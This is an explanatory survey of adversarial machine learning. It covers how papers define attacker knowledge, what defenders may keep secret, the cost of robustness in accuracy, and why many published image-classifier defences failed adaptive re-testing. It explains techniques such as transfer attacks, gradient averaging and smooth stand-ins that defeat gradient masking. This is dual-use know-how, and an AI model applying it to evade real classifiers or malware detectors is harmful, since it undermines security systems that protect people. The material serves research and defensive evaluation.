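Most papers describe what the attacker knows with two terms, "white-box" and "black-box", but they don't agree on what the terms mean. Apruzzese and colleagues collected definitions from papers on attacks. In one paper, a white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the training data. In another, a white-box attacker knows the model but not the training data, and a third paper calls this attacker "grey-box". In one paper, a black-box attacker knows nothing about the model and has no similar data, while in another the attacker already has models trained for the same task. One paper states in a single sentence that its attacker has no access to the model and that the attacker has API access, which allows sending queries to the model.

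More recent papers still disagree about what "black-box" and "white-box" mean. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), a black-box attacker sees only the top label for each input. The black-box attacker in *Divided We Fall* (2025) also doesn't know whether the model has a defence. In *Keep It Real* (2025), which studies a defence based on image compression, "black-box" means only that the attacker is unaware of the defence. That attacker may use the classifier's gradients, which would count as white-box access in other papers. For white-box attackers, Jung and Szyller include knowledge of the defence mechanism, while *Divided We Fall* includes knowledge of the training data. A reader who sees "60% robust accuracy under black-box attack" therefore can't tell whether the attacker had gradients.

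It's also often unclear whether the "box" is a whole system or a single model inside it. Attackers deal with whole systems, but many papers use "white-box" and "black-box" to describe only the model.

Apruzzese and colleagues recommend replacing terms like "white-box" and "black-box" with a statement of whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component, whether the attacker can read or alter it, and what form the output takes. For example, an attacker might have perfect knowledge of the classifier, zero knowledge of the preprocessing, and up to 100 queries that each return only the final label.

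Fenaux and Kerschbaum rank kinds of attacker knowledge. One kind ranks above another if an attacker can work out the second from the first. Weights rank above scores because anyone with the weights can compute the scores, and scores rank above labels because the label is the class with the highest score. Neither weights nor training data ranks above the other, so a defence needs separate tests against an attacker who has the weights and one who has the training data. None of the recent attack papers that Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered gave the attacker any information about a defence.

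### What may a defender keep secret?

Cryptographers have long followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning. A defender can't count on hiding how a defence works, even from attackers who can't see the model, but may keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't extract any of it by querying the system.

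Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input pass both tests. The attacker may know the odds of each draw, but past draws don't reveal the next one. A fixed hidden vector that the defender adds to every output fails the second test, because a single query can expose it. If the attacker knows that the network should output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and instead sees (0.9, −0.1, 0.2), subtracting the first from the second gives the hidden vector, (0.2, −0.3, 0.1).

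The key that scrambles files for Gmail's file-type classifier is a less clear case. Replacing it means retraining the classifier, which is harder than changing a password. But the researchers trained 512 substitute classifiers with other keys for a single experiment, so retraining is evidently practical.

A secret can pass both tests and still not protect anything. Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it. The defence had kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack its designers tried, and they considered it computationally impossible to attack many more of the random choices at once. Athalye and colleagues never learned which random choices the defence made, but they knew the probabilities, so they averaged the gradient over many simulated choices and found changes to the picture that worked for nearly all of them. Accuracy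 fell to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

### Why hiding the weights isn't enough

Most companies keep their models' weights private, but an attacker can get round this with a transfer attack, which means finding an input that fools a substitute model trained for the same task and then submitting it to the target. The attacker may need only that one query, so limiting queries doesn't help. If the weights leak, retraining the model may not help much either, because an input that transfers between separately trained models may well fool the retrained one.

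The attacker still has to guess what the target is like. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) measured how wrong guesses affect an attack's success. They trained 72 classifiers on three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, and varied the source of the pictures (Bing or Google), the architecture, and the balance between the two classes. They then used each classifier as a substitute to attack every classifier for the same task, with seven published attacks, six of which use gradients.

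Attacks worked much less well when the substitute and the target had different architectures. Most then almost always failed, even though they could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the usual limit. The best attack, which was designed for transfer, still did well on telling men from women, the task where the classifiers were least accurate. In about a quarter of comparisons, a crude edit that needed no substitute, such as blurring or drawing a black box, beat one of the seven published attacks.

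Making an example of the rarer class pass for the more common one was easier than the reverse. Malware is usually rarer than harmless software in training data, so this imbalance favours malware authors, who want their malware to pass as harmless.

Secret weights therefore make attacks less reliable, but how much less depends on how well the attacker guesses. Reported results for a defence that relies on secret weights should cover good guesses as well as bad ones.

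### Who moves first?

Gilmer and colleagues want the rules of the game to specify who moves first. If the attacker commits to a method first, that method produces a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender can collect samples and train a model to handle or detect them. If the defender commits first, the attacker can study the finished system and design inputs for it, so there is no fixed distribution to learn. Some published detectors worked well on adversarial examples made in advance but failed against new ones designed to evade them. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules about the order of play might have avoided the dispute over these detectors.

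Let R(f, a) be the error rate when the defender uses model f and the attacker uses method a. The two orders of play give

attacker first: the maximum over a of [ the minimum over f of R(f, a) ]

defender first: the minimum over f of [ the maximum over a of R(f, a) ]

The first value is never larger than the second, because whoever moves last can respond to the other's choice. Under the standard rules, the defender moves first, which gives the second value.

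Transfer attacks don't quite fit either order, because the attacker chooses a substitute without seeing the target. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) treats them as games in which both sides move at once. It tests nine transfer attacks across 181 image classifiers, some ordinary and some hardened against attack, and finds that attackers did best when the substitute and target were both ordinary or both hardened. On CIFAR-10, ordinary substitutes reduced the accuracy of ordinary targets by 49 percentage points more than the best hardened substitute did. Against hardened targets, even the least effective hardened substitute reduced accuracy by 4.6 points more than ordinary ones did. Earlier benchmarks used only ordinary substitutes, and so underestimated the damage to accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

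A small invented example shows what each order of play is worth. The table gives the target's error rate under attack.

| | Ordinary substitute | Hardened substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary target | 60% | 15% |
| Hardened target | 18% | 23% |

If the defender moves first and the attacker can see the choice, the defender should use the hardened model, which gives an error rate of 23%. If the attacker moves first, their best choice is the ordinary substitute, and the error rate is 18% once the defender responds with the hardened model. If both move at once, the defender does best by using the ordinary model at random one time in ten, which gives an average error rate of 22.2% whichever substitute the attacker picks.

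Hiding the choice saves the defender only 0.8 points here, though it would save more if a wrong guess hurt the attacker more. It also respects Kerckhoffs' principle, because the attacker may know that the odds are one in ten as long as they don't know the draw. A company that always uses the hardened model and keeps this quiet relies on a weaker secret, since a single leak reveals it permanently.

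### Games that repeat

Spammers and filter operators take turns indefinitely, so neither side's first move matters much. A spammer finds wording that gets through, the operators collect examples and retrain the filter, and the spammer tries something else. Gilmer and colleagues call a defence reactive if it can adapt to current attacks and proactive if it must anticipate them. They found that many papers on detectors didn't make clear which kind they proposed.

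A reactive defence can be enough when the attacker gains little from each success and the defender responds quickly. Sophos's head of AI bet on such a defence when he relied on blocking published attacks within hours. A reactive defence is little use to the owner of a stolen phone, because the thief has to unlock the phone only once. Malware detectors fall somewhere in between. According to Gilmer and colleagues, companies often deploy them assuming that a motivated attacker could fool them, and use them to catch known families of malware or to pass files to the right expert.

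Defenders can also react before an attack succeeds. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that an attacker who needs many queries is easy to spot because each query closely resembles the last. They ran a score-based attack against a hardened CIFAR-10 classifier. Without monitoring, the attack succeeded in all 100 trials, after 72 queries on average. With a detector that compared each query with the previous 50, it succeeded before detection in only 13.

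Mixing harmless pictures in with the probes raised this to at most 23, until the gaps between probes grew so long that earlier ones had dropped out of the detector's memory. With gaps that long, the attack almost always succeeded. An attacker can also avoid detection by spreading the probes over several accounts, unless the detector compares queries from all users. Monitoring can't stop a transfer attack, which needs no probing.

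### How much should a defence paper assume?

Carlini and colleagues want evaluations to assume by default that the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. A defence that withstands an attacker who knows everything also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse doesn't hold. They see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. An earlier paper by Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker, but only to show that some defences failed even against that attacker, and both now discourage others from citing it as support for that threat model. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender might hide some things, but think any convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model.

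Apruzzese and colleagues reply that attackers with limited knowledge are the more likely threat, and that reviewers shouldn't reject a defence merely because it addresses them. One of their reviewers objected that a defence can reasonably rely on attackers being able only to send queries, but not on their ignorance of what the defender is doing. Apruzzese and colleagues accepted this distinction, so both sides can support a defence whose method is public and whose weights are secret.

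Eykholt and colleagues object more strongly, arguing that the worst-case default has made reviewers strict with defences and lenient with attacks. Their example of leniency is a 2023 paper about hospital staff who want to read a patient's records without setting off an anomaly detector. The paper assumes that a doctor or nurse has full access to the detector's model. Even its test of limited knowledge gives the attacker 30% of the access log, or about 24,700 entries a week. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor working seven days would see about 140. Anyone with the access the attack requires would probably work in IT and could bypass the detector altogether.

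They also dispute a remark by Athalye and colleagues that limiting an attacker's computing power is not meaningful. They disagree partly because the two groups mean different resources. A defender can't control how long attackers run their own computers, so a defence that only makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one is no more robust. But a defender can count queries to its own service and cut off anyone who sends too many. A limit belongs in a threat model if the defender can enforce it, and the evaluation should then test how well the enforcement works.

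### What companies let outsiders do

The 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues gives some idea of which assumptions hold in practice. They asked 271 practitioners whether third parties could see the training data, see the model, send it inputs, or see its outputs. Most commonly, practitioners let outsiders send inputs and see outputs but nothing more (32.8%). Another 25.1% gave no access, and 7.4% accepted inputs without showing the result. Only 4.1% gave outsiders enough access for a white-box attack, while 34.6% gave enough for a query-based one. A quarter of participants left at least one of the four questions unanswered, so the true shares may be higher.

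The number of queries was mostly all or nothing:

| Queries allowed | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Of the 11 query-based attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared with these answers, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8% of participants reported. They conclude that research concentrates on an uncommon case. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on systems that allow more, which covers at least 24% of participants. Reducing the queries needed from 500 to 200 would add hardly any systems, while reducing them to well below 100 could add the systems of as many as 15.5% of participants.

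These answers describe the access companies mean to give, but companies sometimes give more by mistake, as the face-recognition company with the badly configured web service did. Hidden weights may also be less of an obstacle than you would expect from the 4.1%, because 48.1% of participants said they took a model from a third party and trained it further on their own data. If that original model is public, an attacker can download it and start from a good substitute.

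## Does robustness to small changes make a system safer?

The simplest attack on a classifier is to submit unaltered inputs, one after another, until it gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, because a classifier's error rate on an ordinary test set predicts how well the attack will work. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it, since each made some errors on unaltered inputs.

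If a classifier errs on a share e of ordinary inputs, and the attacker submits n of them at random, then

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If a classifier has an error rate of 5%, an attacker with 20 tries has a 64% chance of at least one success. Many defences make a classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs. If a defence raises the error rate to 13%, that chance rises to 94%, and the number of tries the attacker needs for an even chance of success falls from 14 to five.

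People already do something like this for fun. The phone app Not Hotdog classifies pictures by whether they contain a hot dog, and Gilmer and colleagues found Twitter users showing off pictures that had fooled it, including ones of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Presumably none of these users needed to know anything about machine learning.

The attack works only if the attacker can try repeatedly and use any input that fails. An advertising network with one advertisement to show gets a single try, so its chance of success rises from 5% to 13%, rather than from 64% to 94% as it would with repeated tries. Extra errors also don't help a malware author if they are all harmless files labelled malicious. Gilmer and colleagues recommend assuming that a higher test error makes a system less secure. That is a sensible default, but the error rate on the inputs an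 attacker would send is a better measure.

A very low error rate doesn't protect a classifier from someone who can search for errors. Gilmer and colleagues cite experiments on an artificial dataset where an adversary reliably found errors even though the classifier failed on fewer than one input in 100 million. There is also a proof that networks can become much more robust in the l_2 norm on that dataset only by making far fewer ordinary errors. The proof doesn't extend to photographs.

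### Goodfellow's objection

Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his four co-authors about the test set attack, and the paper gives his view in a separate section. He argued that a random test set doesn't represent the conditions a system faces under attack. For security, the number of possible errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find one, whether it works every time, and whether it also fools other models.

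His example is the fast gradient sign method, which makes one altered version of each picture. These altered pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible pictures, yet nearly every one fools an undefended classifier. A defence that fixed only these errors would hardly change the total number of errors, but it would take away a very convenient attack.

The disagreement is partly about which attacker to expect. An attacker who can choose the starting picture can use one that the model already misclassifies. Someone who has to get one particular picture past a filter usually can't rely on such errors, but can use the gradient to alter almost any picture so that the model misclassifies it.

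Goodfellow advised estimating the real conditions as closely as possible. It is usually too optimistic to assume that nobody will attack, and too pessimistic to assume that every input comes from an attacker. Whether to accept a loss of clean accuracy then depends on how common attacks are.

### How often must attacks come for a defence to pay?

Suppose an ordinary classifier gets 95% of normal inputs right and 0% of attacked ones. A defended classifier gets 87% and 55%. If a share q of all inputs are attacks, the percentages they get right overall are

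ordinary: 95 × (1 − q) + 0 × q

defended: 87 × (1 − q) + 55 × q

These are equal when 8 × (1 − q) = 55 × q, which gives q = 8/63, or about 13%. If attacks are rarer than that, the defence causes more errors than it prevents. In general, if the defence loses C points of clean accuracy and gains R points of accuracy under attack,

break-even frequency = C / (C + R)

The simpler formula from Raff and colleagues, which assumes that the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on clean ones, gives a break-even frequency of 8.4% here. Both formulas treat all errors as equally harmful. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, R is multiplied by ten and the break-even frequency drops to 1.4%.

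The calculation also assumes that attackers follow the standard rules. If only one attack in ten stays within epsilon, and the other nine beat both classifiers, the average gain falls from 55 points to 5.5 and the break-even frequency rises to 59%. The share of attacks within epsilon may also fall once a company deploys the defence, because anyone who can make a larger change then has a reason to do so.

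### What happened to one published figure

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed a defence for ImageNet classifiers. Logits are the raw scores that a network gives each label before it turns them into probabilities. Logit pairing adds a penalty during training whenever the logits for a picture differ from those for an attacked version of it. Under targeted white-box attacks that could change each pixel by up to 16/255, the defended network classified 27.9% of pictures correctly, compared with 1.5% for an earlier defence and 3.9% for the paper's own version of adversarial training. Its accuracy on unattacked pictures fell to 72%.

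They also plotted total accuracy against the frequency of attacks, and Gilmer and colleagues reproduced the plot as an example of how to justify a trade-off. In it, logit pairing overtakes the undefended network once attacks make up 7.1% of inputs. Ordinary adversarial training is not the best choice at any frequency, although it has better clean accuracy than logit pairing and is more robust than no defence.

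The attack behind the plot took only ten steps. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked a released model with up to 1,000 steps in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, published in the same month as Gilmer and colleagues' paper. The model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attacker got the chosen label 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack brought accuracy down to 0.1%. The defence's designers accepted these results but replied that the published 27.9% came from other models, which they had not released. The attack therefore shows that the released model is not robust, but only casts doubt on the published score.

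Another released model, trained for Tiny ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet), did little better when Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). Its accuracy was 31.8% under a ten-step attack, but only 3.6% when the attack took 400 larger steps from each of 100 random starting positions. They also trained their own models and found that logit pairing sometimes helped a little. On CIFAR-10 it gained about three points over the best adversarially trained network. On Tiny ImageNet, adding it to full adversarial training gained 0.2 points under attack and lost 4.2 points of clean accuracy, so it would raise overall accuracy only if at least 95% of inputs were attacks.

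The break-even frequency of 7.1% is just as sensitive to the strength of the attack. If the plot uses the ImageNet accuracies of 27.9% with the defence and 0.7% without it, 7.1% implies a loss of about two points of clean accuracy. If a stronger attack cuts the 27.9% to 0.6% and the undefended network's accuracy to zero, the same loss gives a break-even frequency of about 78%.

Reported robust accuracy is an upper bound, while the accuracy of ordinary networks really does fall to about zero under attack. Estimates of R therefore tend to be too high, and estimates of the break-even frequency too low.

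### The best scores in 2026

*VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, compares 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model under each set of rules. The last column applies the break-even formula, assuming that the best ordinary model gets nothing right under attack and that all errors are equally harmful.

| Pictures and limit | Clean accuracy, best ordinary model | Clean accuracy, most robust model | Robust accuracy | Break-even frequency |
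|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_∞, 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, l_2, 0.5 | 99.5% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4% |
| CIFAR-100, l_∞, 8/255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% | 32% |
| ImageNet, l_∞, 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 16% |

(CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. One caption in *VanillaBench* gives 64% as the top robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which contradicts the 75.3% in the paper's own results.)

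Part of the gap in clean accuracy comes from the better designs of the best ordinary models. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the robust models score an average of 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 under the l_∞ rules, 8.5 lower on ImageNet and 17.5 lower on CIFAR-100. About half of these matches are approximate. These smaller gaps are a fairer measure of how much accuracy is lost through robust training. But a company choosing a model can deploy the best ordinary one, so the larger gaps between that model and the robust ones are more relevant to its decision.

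The record on CIFAR-10 rose from the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017 to 71% in 2023 and over 75% in 2024. No model on the list is newer than 2024.

More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. Their best network learned from 300 million synthetic pictures and reached 74% on CIFAR-10. The curves level off at about 90%, however large the network or good the data. Even getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

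Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people some of the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that people would also get only about 90% right, because the original label no longer fits roughly a tenth of attacked pictures. One altered picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. If a change within epsilon alters the right answer for a tenth of the pictures, a perfect score is impossible, and some of the network's answers that are counted as errors are reasonable.

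Better defences may partly explain this. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that changes designed to fool a robust network also fool people more often than changes designed to fool an ordinary one.

### What happens outside the limit

In July 2018, the best defence on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, was the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Nobody had broken it within its stated limit, a change of up to 0.3 to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. When Mosbach and colleagues trained their own network the same way, it still got 88% of digits right under their strongest attack.

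Gilmer and colleagues tested the defence under a different rule, which required the picture to still clearly show the original digit. This represented an attacker who posts pictures to harass someone and doesn't care if they look odd. The attack preserved every pixel brighter than 0.7 and all pixels within a distance of two from those, and changed the rest of the background freely. The digits remained readable, but the defended network's accuracy fell to 0%.

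A larger epsilon wouldn't solve this. The background changes were so big that any l_p limit wide enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits. A network trained to ignore every change within that limit would have to give a 3 and an 8 the same label.

The second attack drew a line across the picture at a random angle. It needed no knowledge of the network, its weights or its training data, so an attacker could carry it out by trying different lines in a drawing program. The median number of queries before an error was six. If every random line were equally likely to work, that would mean a success rate of at least 11% per try.

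Neither result refutes the defence's claim, which covered only changes within the limit. The test had no undefended network for comparison, so it can't show whether adversarial training made these attacks harder or easier. It does show that a network can do well under the standard rules and still be useless against an attacker who only has to preserve the content.

### Necessary but not sufficient

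Carlini and colleagues defend the standard rules by arguing that a system that fails within the limit will "almost certainly" fail against a more realistic attacker, though success within it guarantees nothing. Rando and colleagues likewise describe robustness within the limit as necessary but not sufficient.

Whether failure carries over in this way depends on the attacker's action space. Let B be the set of inputs within epsilon of the starting point, and A the set of inputs that a real attacker can submit. If A contains all of B, the real attacker can use every adversarial example in B, and therefore

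accuracy against the real attacker ≤ accuracy within epsilon

If A leaves out part of B, all the errors may lie in that part, which the attacker can't reach, so the inequality can fail.

For an attacker who uploads digital pictures, A contains nearly all of B. They can set any pixel to any value, and a change of 8/255 seldom destroys the content, though it sometimes does, as it did with the horse. For malware and network traffic, much of B consists of inputs an attacker couldn't build, so a detector can fail on thousands of them and still catch every real attack. Objects in front of a camera fall in between, because a printed pattern can't control each pixel separately.

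The attacker also needs enough knowledge to find the errors. The usual test within epsilon assumes white-box access, so failing it doesn't mean that an attacker without the weights would succeed. A defence can therefore improve security without being robust to white-box attacks. Gmail's defence for its file-type classifier hinders attackers who lack the key, although someone with full access could still defeat it.

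Even where the inequality holds, it gives only an upper bound on accuracy against a real attacker. Suppose one classifier scores 20% within epsilon and another scores 75%. Against an attacker who can make all the same changes and more, the first will score at most 20% and the second at most 75%, but both could score 0%, as the MNIST defence did when Gilmer and colleagues changed the background. A low score within epsilon can therefore rule a classifier out, but a higher score is not evidence that it is safer against that attacker.

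By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues saw little sign of the hoped-for progress on larger problems. The best defences trained directly on the quantity the benchmark measured, and their robustness didn't seem to carry over to other kinds of change.

Rando and colleagues still defend studying such restricted problems as a way to gain scientific understanding. Researchers can compare methods and measure progress on them, and if they can't solve a carefully defined problem, they have little hope of solving a vaguer and harder one. This is a good argument for doing the research, but not for deploying the resulting models.

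### Does training on unrealistic attacks help against realistic ones?

Researchers can also measure whether robustness carries over from unrealistic attacks to realistic ones. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) did this for text, botnet traffic and Windows malware in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They trained models on adversarial examples that no real attacker could or would use, then attacked the models with realistic ones. This kind of training would save a lot of computing time if it worked, because each realistic example took between four and 22,650 times as long to produce.

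- **Text.** The realistic attack replaced words with synonyms, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "faintly executed comedy". The unrealistic one put in typing errors such as "pKorly", and a spelling checker undid 87% of its successes.
- **Botnets.** A botnet is a group of hijacked computers, and the detectors looked for its traffic. The realistic attack kept related features consistent, such as the number of packets and the number of bytes. The unrealistic one was projected gradient descent, which ignored these rules and never produced a valid list of features.
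- **Malware.** The realistic attack edited actual Windows programs and ran them in isolation to check that they still worked. Three unrealistic attacks edited only the list of features.

The table shows accuracy against the realistic attack.

| Task | No adversarial training | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
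| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 75.4–76.8% | 95.2% |

For text, training on typing errors produced between 12% and 31% of the improvement that training on synonyms did. For botnets, training on the unrealistic attack protected the detectors completely and reduced their ordinary performance less than realistic training did. On the Virut traffic, a standard score for telling botnets from normal traffic fell from 80 to 79 after unrealistic training and to 72 after realistic training. For malware, training on the unrealistic attacks was practically useless.

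Adding more unrealistic examples did not help. For text, using four times as many typing errors brought no further improvement, and for malware, raising the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000 did not improve accuracy.

To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the directions in which the attacks moved each input, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnets and about 0.9 for text, but only 0.39 for malware. They also measured how far each attack moved an input, as a multiple of the distance to the nearest genuine example of the class the attacker wanted. The realistic malware attack moved programs about 42 times that distance, while the unrealistic ones moved them at most 0.02 times.

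Both botnet attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, so training against one also protected against the other. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples help when they change the same features as realistic ones and move inputs about as far in the same direction.

These conditions fit the three cases, but Dyrmishi and colleagues worked them out after seeing the results. The text case met the conditions on direction and distance, yet protection was only partial. They attribute this to the synonym examples being more spread out, which adds another condition. On two of the three botnets, the realistic attack moved inputs about four times as far as the unrealistic one, a difference they count as small.

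The tasks also differed in model type and training method. The malware detector was a random forest, which has no gradients, so the researchers had to create the gradient-based examples on a separate neural network. That could explain why those examples didn't help, but the other two unrealistic attacks didn't need gradients, and their examples didn't help either.

The perfect botnet scores measure accuracy against one attack with a fixed limit, so a better attack might lower them. The "realistic" attack also edited lists of features, so its realism depends on whether its rules guarantee that real traffic could have those features.

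Only the botnet and malware tests included training on changes within an l_p limit, and they gave opposite results. Finding out whether such training will protect a particular system therefore requires collecting some realistic attacks on it and running a test. The test can be small, since Dyrmishi and colleagues found that unrealistic examples that didn't help in small numbers didn't help in large numbers either.

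## Why did so many defences fail when they were tested again?

Logit pairing was one of many defences that did far worse once outsiders attacked them. In three studies published between 2017 and 2020, researchers re-tested 32 defences and at least partly defeated 30. Nicholas Carlini, then one of the field's most active attackers, co-wrote all three.

### Three rounds of re-testing

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. A detector tries to recognise that someone has tampered with a picture, so that the system can reject it instead of having to label it correctly. Three of the ten used a second neural network to separate normal pictures from adversarial ones. On handwritten digits, two very similar detectors among these three caught at least 98% of adversarial examples from an attacker who ignored them. When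 Carlini and Wagner designed the attack to fool the detector as well as the classifier, it succeeded every time against both detectors, and the changes to the digits were only 10–13% larger.

When the attacker knew about the detectors, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

The remedy was to test each defence with an adaptive attack, designed specifically against that defence by someone who knows how it works. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed to resist white-box attackers but offered no proof. Seven worked by making gradients useless to the attacker. The team broke six of these completely and one partly, while keeping to each paper's threat model. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, one of them by Mądry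 and colleagues, and their claims held up.

Testing had improved by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they chose, using only well-known techniques. Most of the thirteen added no robustness.

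The table gives five examples, all on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues re-tested the first two, and Tramèr and colleagues the rest.

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy when re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the picture with a more typical one nearby | 46% | 9% |
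| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines many yes-or-no classifiers | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ from one another | 48% | 0% |

There is little sign that these attackers picked easy targets. The 2018 study covered every paper of the relevant kind at one conference. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas and reported on all of them. For twelve of the thirteen defences, the designers replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

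### How a defence can hide its gradient

The seven defences from 2018 all caused gradient masking, which means that the attacker no longer has a useful gradient but the errors are still there. (Athalye and colleagues call it "obfuscated gradients" when the defence's design makes this unavoidable.) The linear classifier described earlier shows how it happens. It gives the malicious file (0.4, 0.6, 0.3) a score of 0.08 and lets through any file that scores zero or below. Suppose someone defends it by rounding every feature to the nearest tenth before the classifier computes the score. The file's features are already tenths, so its score is still 0.08.

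An attacker who relies on gradients needs to know how the score changes when a feature changes slightly. Raising the first feature from 0.4 to 0.401 doesn't change the score, because 0.401 rounds back to 0.4. The same is true of the other two features, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0). With no direction to move in, the fast gradient sign method leaves the file unchanged. It would do the same to almost any file, because the score changes only at the exact points where a feature starts rounding to a different tenth. In a test that used only this attack, measured robust accuracy would be as high as clean accuracy.

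But the altered file (0.3, 0.7, 0.2), which fooled the original classifier, still scores −0.02, since rounding doesn't change it. The attacker now needs to change each feature by only 0.051, because (0.349, 0.651, 0.249) rounds to (0.3, 0.7, 0.2). The original classifier was not fooled until the change reached 0.08. Rounding has therefore made the classifier less robust for this file, while making it look perfect.

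He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked a defence that rounds each pixel to one of a smaller number of shades. This and a similar blurring step had stopped 84–100% of adversarial examples when attackers took no account of the defence. He and colleagues ran an ordinary attack from many random starting positions and checked after each step whether the rounded picture was also misclassified. On handwritten digits, they succeeded at least 99% of the time at every level of rounding. The average l_2 distance they needed was almost the same with 16 shades as with 256 (1.39 instead of 1.38), but rose to 3.86 with only black and white. So the coarsest rounding made the attacker's task harder, but far less than the original tests had suggested.

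### How attackers get a gradient back

To attack defences that use rounding or similar steps, Athalye and colleagues run the input through the real defence to get the score, but compute the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced that step. The simplest replacement for rounding is a function that leaves its input unchanged, since a rounded value is close to the original. In the example, the gradient is then (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) again. One step against it produces (0.3, 0.7, 0.2), and the attacker can confirm on the real, rounding classifier that this file gets through.

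On a deep network, the stand-in makes each gradient slightly wrong, so the attack usually takes more steps. The attacker must also use the real defence when computing the score, because attacks that used the stand-in for both the score and the gradient worked much less well or not at all.

This is how thermometer encoding's accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 30%. The defence encodes each pixel value as a run of ones followed by zeros, so with ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from zero to one with a ramp when they computed gradients. The resulting 30% is well below the 47% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The network had trained on examples from an attack that the encoding had weakened, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

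Testers can handle a defence that makes random choices by averaging the gradient over many random draws, as Athalye and colleagues did against randomly resized pictures. Suppose that raising a pixel raises the loss by 3 for half the draws and lowers it by 1 for the other half. An attacker who uses the gradient from a single draw changes the pixel in the wrong direction half the time. Over many draws the average effect is +1, so the attacker should raise the pixel. One of the 2018 defences randomly switched off some of the network's neurons, and its designers had tested it with a single step based on a single draw. Averaging ten gradients at every step and fixing a numerical fault reduced its accuracy to zero.

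PixelDefend masked gradients in a third way. It repairs a picture through a very long chain of calculations, and a gradient passing back through it can shrink to nothing or grow out of control. Its designers had ruled out an attack on the whole system because of this problem and the amount of computation needed. The smooth stand-in avoided the problem by skipping the chain when computing gradients.

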